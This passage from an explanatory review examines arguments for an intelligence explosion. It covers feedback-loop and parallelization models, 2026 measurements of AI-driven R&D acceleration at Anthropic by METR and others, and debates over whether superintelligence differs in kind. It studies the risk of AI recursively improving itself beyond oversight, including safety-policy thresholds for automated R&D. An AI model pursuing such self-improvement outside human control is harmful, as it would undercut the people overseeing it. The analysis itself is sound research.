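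The longest loops involve hardware. In Ord's example, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Some of these loops may get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it.

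The theorem would be little reassurance if the quickest loops could produce gains indefinitely. A system that doubled its capability every second would never reach a singularity, but its growth would be too fast for people to notice the difference. Ord argues that the quickest loops change only a small part of what goes into AI R&D, so they soon run out of improvements. Experiments with self-editing agents are consistent with this, because their gains seem to level off while the language model stays the same.

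How fast progress can go therefore depends largely on how much AI can shorten the slower loops. AI could find ways to train its successors faster, and Ord discusses a model by Eth and Davidson in which it does so repeatedly. But he expects training time to eventually reach a minimum, because training adjusts a model's weights in steps and each step needs the weights from the one before. If a run needs 500,000 steps and each takes at least ten seconds, the run will last at least about 58 days. A second data centre could host another run at the same time, but it wouldn't shorten the first.

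### The limits of parallel research

Automation could give a company millions of AI researchers, but they would speed up progress only if they could work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team adds nothing if it produces the same blueprint as the first, unlike a second robot factory, which doubles output.

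Trammell finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Standard growth models allow for some duplication of work, but they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by the same proportion, even if that proportion is small. This implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress.

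Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that tests many factory layouts at once and software for managing teams of AI agents. At any time, this technology limits how many researchers can be useful.

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and tools that can coordinate up to 10,000. Each year the number of researchers rises tenfold and the limit doubles. After one year, all 10,000 researchers are useful. After two years, the company has 100,000 researchers but can use only 40,000, and after three it has a million but can use only 80,000. Useful research effort grows tenfold in the first year but only doubles in the third.

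If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that case, a return to research above one, which Eth and Davidson found likely for AI software, is not enough to predict an explosion. A return below one would still rule out an explosion when outside inputs are fixed.

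AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code, records and everything they have learned without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit sharply, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than people.

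Solomonoff was more optimistic, arguing in an afterthought to his 1985 essay that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can in words. The LessWrong post *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly predicts that AI agents able to exchange their internal states directly would mostly solve the coordination problem. But better communication would not shorten an experiment whose steps have to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, under which such steps set a hard limit on how much parallel work can speed up a task.

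Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on parallel research rises, and Trammell does not say it will necessarily delay an explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed time. The results would show at what group size agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size could increase with better coordination tools. Researchers could also check whether past improvements depended on earlier ones. If they did not, a large group could have found them all at once.

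### A model with a built-in delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines diminishing returns and delay in one model. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

A small head start grows if R = χa/σ is above one and fades if it is below, much as in the elasticity condition of Cunningham and colleagues. Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. For example, if a small gain could make research 6 per cent more productive, half of this benefit survives, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder, then R is 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5 and the head start grows.

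The delay, τ, limits how fast a head start grows but does not affect whether it grows. Adding researchers or chips speeds up growth only to a point, because a head start can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the delay to three months would raise this limit to about fivefold.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay. The scenarios assume that, without feedback, it would take 24 years to reach AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across a broad range of tasks. They also assume that capability has a ceiling, with AGI set at 50 per cent of the way to it and superintelligence at 80 per cent.

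| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a, χ and σ to show different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured them, so these results are not forecasts. In the second row, R never reaches one, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the last row, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than the six-month delay, so nothing the AI discovers after reaching AGI has time to feed back, and all of the acceleration during that step comes from earlier improvements. A delay therefore prevents a singularity, but superintelligence could still arrive with little warning.

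A loop can also run through several companies. Suppose each of three companies has an R of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.3 from each of the other two. The combined figure is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, so improvements grow across the group even though they would fade inside any one company. The length of a round then includes the time ideas take to spread between companies, and someone who studied only one company could miss the loop.

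### Why short-term measurements cannot settle the question

The two columns of the Solomonoff table are identical until year 3.75, so measuring speed alone before then would not reveal whether growth was heading for infinity or for a steady sixteenfold a year. That depends on how short the later rounds can become.

In general, whether the generation times have a finite sum depends on all of them, so it can't be determined from the first thousand. Rising growth rates don't settle it either. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points. Growth would be super-exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date, even though many readers of the economic models would expect a singularity from the first three months.

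Small measurement errors also matter. If capability, A, grows at a rate equal to A, its growth is exponential, but if the rate is A^1.001, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. After capability has risen a thousandfold, the two growth rates differ by only 0.7 per cent, which is far less than any current test of AI could detect.

In Burtsev's model, it is similarly hard to tell from the speed of progress whether the reproduction number, R, is above one. At the scenarios' starting values, an R of 1.1 would make a small head start grow by only about 0.8 per cent a year, which would look like ordinary progress. But rapid progress could come from more chips and staff while R stayed below one.

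Ord still counts an elasticity above one as evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one as evidence against it. But he thinks it also matters how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Companies could measure generation times directly, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report them, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

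## Acceleration measured at AI companies

In 2026, data from inside AI companies began to show how much of the development work AI does and whether models are improving faster as a result. The most detailed data are about Anthropic, which published some in June. METR gathered more inside the company that autumn.

### Code and staff productivity

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company merged into its main codebase. By May 2026 the share was above 80 per cent, according to Anthropic. The true share may be higher, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's code, and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other programs generate automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

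These figures support the first step of the argument in its loose form, since Claude now writes much of the software used to build its successors. But they don't show that development is faster, because Claude's share could be just as high if engineers would have written the same code equally quickly.

Output per engineer is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also comes from work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful but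 did not save Anthropic four years, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people across Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such surveys are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on model use and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the difficulty people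 have in judging how much AI helps them.

Anthropic now has a practical problem with the second step, ensuring that the changes a system keeps are improvements. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. A Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it may overlook some of the same errors as the model that writes the code.

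### Tests of research skill

Three of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring improver ability, the subject of the third step. In one, each new model gets the same code for training a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

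Every model gets the same task, so the test fairly compares how well they speed up code. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns that the result does not represent a speed-up in real training, where engineers have already removed many of the inefficiencies. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to Gemini cut training time by 1 per cent.

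In another test, this time of judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

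These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would win about 42 per cent of the comparisons. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess what would have happened.

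In the last test, Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model scored 80 when trained on correct answers, the researchers' result would raise the strong model's score under weak supervision to about 64.6, and the agents' result would raise it to 79.4.

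The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The project therefore shows that agents can do research when they have a reliable score to work towards. *TASTE* found that they do much worse when they have to judge proposals without one.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff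 numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

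| Method | Recent growth, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR considered its other evidence too and concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

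The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the first explanation is correct, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9, but if the second is correct, it could still be 1.9.

A single leap could also look like acceleration. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals, or spent an unusual amount of compute on Mythos, bringing later progress forward. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they kept improving faster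 than the old trend. But on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump together with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits METR's graph quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a higher rate keeps adding to capability, while a jump adds to it only once.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right, feedback from AI can speed up a company's progress well before AI runs the whole process. This acceleration is better evidence for the third step than any single test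 of research skill, because it concerns the rate at which new models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the fifth step.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on the removed evidence, and it notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic,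 so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that benchmarks can score, which can differ greatly from real work. In March 2026, METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Benchmarks can also understate progress, because models now get nearly everything right on some of them, leaving little room for scores to rise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

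Anthropic had been more cautious in its own public account in August, which reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but in the private version it also called it "plausible" that the company had passed 2. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for progress at twice the previous fastest sustained rate, if automated AI R&D is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the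 threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a three-stage inference to estimate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra separates software from chips by treating a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one doubling a year, twice the pace means four doublings a year instead of two. Training compute still contributes only one, so software must contribute three, or three times as many as before. If software used to contribute more than compute, a smaller multiple would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

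Next comes the work of finding better algorithms, which takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays on its previous course, doubling the speed requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

The last stage accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If software improves three times as fast, a company reaches in four months the problems it would otherwise have faced after a year. It has had only four months to hire more people, so AI has to do the work that later hires would have done. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, AI may have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten. This means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they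 would duplicate work and wait for one another.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. With equal contributions at both of the first two stages, and before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Overall pace, as a multiple of the old one | Software pace | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 times | 25 times |

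The 1.8 row applies if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. The 1.4 row uses METR's estimate with all developers included, and the increase in labour it requires is no larger than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff were already reporting in March.

The square root matters as much as the starting figure. If labour had only a third of the weight and experiments had two-thirds, tripling the speed of software progress would take 27 times the labour. If compute were as strict a bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 implies, no amount of labour could even double that speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore takes METR's result as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. This inference is reasonable if AI caused most of the acceleration, but the evidence for that is among the material Anthropic removed.

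Other estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times as fast, and interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight. Anthropic had estimated about 40, roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, but Redwood Research doubts this. If Anthropic were right, METR's figures would be hard to explain, because AI could have caused most of a doubling only if it helped researchers far more than they themselves believe.

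Cotra notes that staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, close to the estimate of ten. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because such self-reports tend to be too high and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI can speed up research this much, some sign of it should appear in public. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected records of discoveries in three areas and looked for a change around the start of 2026.

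Disclosures of security flaws rose most sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics seemed to have accelerated somewhat, though it was hard to measure. That finding is now out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

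In the third area, making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest to AI R&D, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 through better software, and the pace had not changed. The only improvement for which a language model received credit made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Another of the seven records tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as matrices get larger. The exponent had barely moved since 1990 but has since fallen. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof, which lowered it from about 2.37 to exactly 2.25.

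The third area matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a more efficient training algorithm makes the next model cheaper to train. A proof in number theory or a fix for a security flaw shows that AI can make discoveries, but it does not have this effect. The flat records in the third area are therefore some evidence against the third step, at least for the models and tools publicly available in the first half of 2026.

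Progress could be faster inside the companies than outside them, since they have reason to keep better algorithms secret. Anthropic also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 would help with developing leading language models, so outsiders may have had weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff. The few gains that companies have published are modest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and that this made generating text more than 15 per cent more efficient. This helps research because OpenAI can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it would need many more such gains to double the pace of progress.

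### Whether another doubling will follow

Cotra's subtitle says that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Researchers who now do a year's work in about a month would soon need even less time for it. Cotra calls this extrapolation "naive". It assumes the fourth step of the argument, that later gains do not shrink too fast. METR's figures cannot test that assumption because they only compare one period with another. A pace that goes from 1 to 2 might then rise to 4 and 8, level off at 2.5, or stay at 2.

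Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace again, to four times the original, would require software to progress seven times as fast as it originally did, which would take 49 times the original labour. The first doubling needed a ninefold increase in labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by a further 5.4, or more if ideas keep getting harder to find. The second increase is smaller because software already accounts for most of the progress. The extrapolation is therefore not absurd, but it depends on how much each new model adds to research labour and on whether experiments become the bottleneck, and the published data do not settle either question.

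Davidson separates two conclusions people have drawn from METR's assessment. He shifted strongly towards expecting AI to fully automate AI R&D sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He shifted only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after that point. He now thinks better models increase research labour much more than he had expected. But a twofold acceleration rules out only compute bottlenecks that would have appeared by now, and he had always thought it more plausible that bottlenecks would appear later. Progress may also depend on algorithms that help only on larger machines.

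The assessment surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. People who underestimated past progress have reason to take such forecasts more seriously, but the forecasts still depend on the recent trend continuing.

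Epoch AI found a similar acceleration not long before. The best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to more reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also linked it to reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling is in addition to most of that earlier acceleration.

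The earlier near-doubling was not immediately followed by another. METR treats progress over the next year and a half as having a single rate, and the later acceleration apparently had a different cause. The precedent is imperfect, because a new training method speeds up progress without necessarily making the next one easier to find, whereas AI that does research can become more useful with every model. If that feedback is strong enough, the pace should keep rising even while training compute grows no faster than before. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI R&D is done by AI and how it allocates its compute, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor both. A rise in the share of R&D done by AI would not be enough to show that the feedback is getting stronger, because that share could approach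 100 per cent while the models kept improving at the same rate.

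## Difference in kind: when more capability becomes a new sort of capability

The sixth step of the argument requires the gains to add up to a difference in kind, meaning that a system can do what its predecessor could not do even with much more time or many more copies. A company whose models improve twice as fast could still end up with only a quicker and cheaper version of what it already has.

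### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could far outperform a human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a person can do, but much faster. Bostrom calculates that at a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

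Under the definition used here, only quality superintelligence differs from us in kind. An ordinary mind could match a faster one if it had more time, and could match a group if it had enough copies of itself. Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so a system that was only faster than us might still lead to one that was different in kind.

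Many economic models of an intelligence explosion leave out the quality of the AI. Ord points out in the Forethought paper on the dynamics of such explosions that these models measure AI's efficiency, so they predict more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the company could also use some of that labour to make its AI more intelligent. But a model that predicts only more copies can't support the sixth step.

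### Trying the test on hard cases

A chess engine on a processor twice as fast differs only in degree, because the old machine can match it by taking twice as long over each move. But the test needs a limit on time, because without one hardly any computer would differ in kind from another. A program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, or eventually print every proof by printing every possible string of symbols. A fixed program can do whatever a self-modifying one can for much the same reason. The extra resources allowed must therefore be an amount somebody could conceivably supply, such as a million times as much time or a million copies. Any such figure is partly arbitrary, and changing it would reclassify some cases.

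Whether a thousand average mathematicians could replace one great one depends on whether the problem can be solved in separate pieces. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and each mathematician has a one-in-ten chance of having any given idea. If people can see that each idea is useful by itself, the group will almost certainly find all five. If no idea looks useful until one person has all of them, each mathematician has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding the proof, and the whole group has about a 1 per cent chance. A million mathematicians would almost certainly succeed, but if the proof needed ten such ideas, a million would have only a one-in-10,000 chance. A difference in kind can therefore come from simply being able to combine more ideas at once.

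Yudkowsky uses a real chess game as an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, the institute he co-founded. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who planned their moves together on an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently. It was only one game, though, and Kasparov could read the forum.

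Chimpanzees are the clearest case of a difference in kind. No number of them would write a chess manual, however long they lived, unless they first evolved into something else.

Yudkowsky also suggests asking whether the weaker mind could recognise the stronger one's solution before seeing it work. Someone in 1517 could not have told that a design for an air conditioner would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do, and five centuries of work by such people led to the air conditioner, so by the test of time and copies this is a difference of degree. A large enough difference of degree can therefore also make a solution unrecognisable in advance.

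### Arguments for a threshold

In lectures of the late 1940s, von Neumann described a machine that could build others as complex as itself. One part builds whatever a written description specifies, another copies descriptions, and a third controls the other two. Given a description of itself, the machine builds a duplicate and passes on a copy of the description. If someone adds a device to the description, the next machine and its descendants will have that device, so later generations can be more complex. A machine too simple to contain all of these parts can make only things simpler than itself, but von Neumann wrote that above a critical size the process can become "explosive".

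The threshold beyond which a system can produce descendants more complex than itself is real, but software crossed it long ago. A computer virus that copies itself with small changes can do this, and viruses have not become intelligent. Von Neumann's design allows complexity to grow, but nothing in it makes the additions useful.

Turing compared minds to nuclear piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested that most minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. As with Yudkowsky's ratio k for chains of improvements, a tiny change near the threshold can decide whether a chain of ideas dies out or keeps going. But the neutrons in a supercritical pile are the same as those in any other pile, so the comparison supports only a threshold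 for self-sustaining growth, the subject of the fourth step. It leaves open whether the later ideas would be ones that a less productive mind could never have had.

Human evolution is better evidence for a difference in kind. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only people have walked on the Moon. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection favours a larger one only if the extra benefit outweighs the extra energy used. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, so he infers that additional brain tissue became more and more valuable, presumably because better mental "software" made better use of it.

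Human brains may instead have grown because they became easier to feed, for instance when cooking made food easier to digest, or because a large brain helped mainly in outwitting other people. People with brains as large as ours lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city, so much of the present gap between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people accumulated after their brains reached their present size. Evolution may have crossed a threshold when it produced minds that can build up knowledge through language, and there may be no further threshold.

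### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no kind of understanding lies above the human kind. He compares people to computers. An early calculating machine could do only certain sums, and engineers could extend it by adding functions. Once a machine can run any program, further additions change only its speed and memory. Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations. He calls them "universal explainers" because they can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory, and they can add to both with computers. If he is right, an AI could be faster than we are and remember more, but it could not grasp an explanation that we could never understand.

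In Deutsch's favour, people understand atoms and stars, which evolution never prepared them for. But nobody has proved that human understanding is universal, and we would have trouble noticing an explanation we could not grasp.

Deutsch's claim also depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory." A person with pencil and paper can carry out every calculation that a language model does. But a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word, which would take the person more than 6,000 years at one a second. The person would not understand the answer any better at the end. Deutsch's claim is about what minds can do without limits, while the test used here sets a budget. Even if he is right, a machine could still do things that a million people could not do in a million years.

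The practical disagreement is whether people can always break a hard explanation into pieces small enough to handle one at a time. Writing things down makes up for a poor memory, but in the ten-ideas example it helps only if somebody can tell which ideas are worth writing down.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a body, an environment and a set of problems, and he objected to treating it as a property of the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire human abilities, and people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Chollet argued that most of our ability to solve problems is in our books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilisation is already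 a self-improving system, its progress is roughly linear, and better brains would not change that.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods find far more of them than others. His example is a rule by the mathematician Laplace for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next flip will be heads:

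(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule, which uses only the counts of heads and tails, gives the next flip about a two-thirds chance of heads. The rule can learn any bias in the coin. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it will always predict about 50 per cent, whereas a person spots the pattern within a dozen flips. Neither more flips nor a million copies of the rule would help. This is a small example of a difference in kind, even though neither the person nor the rule would do better than chance on a truly random sequence.

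Yudkowsky replies that the arguments about bodies, culture and high IQs would equally show that people cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings. He adds that human brains all share one design, so the narrow range of ability among people is a poor guide to what other designs could do. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days.

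However, Go gives an exact result after every game, and Chollet's case is strongest where feedback is harder to get. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, guessing that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but used ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He also broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up, though he blames human institutions. Chollet therefore has a good argument that a stronger mind's surroundings can slow its progress, but only a weak argument that progress would be no faster than before.

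### When the measure creates the jump

A score can rise to infinity when the system it measures has only become perfect at something. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. The table applies the idea to a system that does a task in steps, with the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps to the first mistake | Chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake |
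|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.003 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 20 | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 | 90 per cent |
| 100 per cent | infinite | 100 per cent |

If reliability reaches 100 per cent on some date, the middle column has a finite-time singularity on that date, yet nothing extraordinary happens to the system. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole, which became infinite at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

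A logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity passes every level, so does its logarithm. Switching between two measures can do so when one has a maximum and the other does not. Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half of the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the model might still lack creativity or be bad at learning from a few examples.

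The right-hand column can also mislead. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent on each step takes the system from almost never finishing the task to nearly always finishing it, even though the change looks small. Whether that is a difference in kind depends on whether there is a reliable way to check finished work. If there is, the weaker system could keep trying until it succeeded, which would take about 170 attempts on average. Otherwise, nobody could tell which attempt had succeeded.

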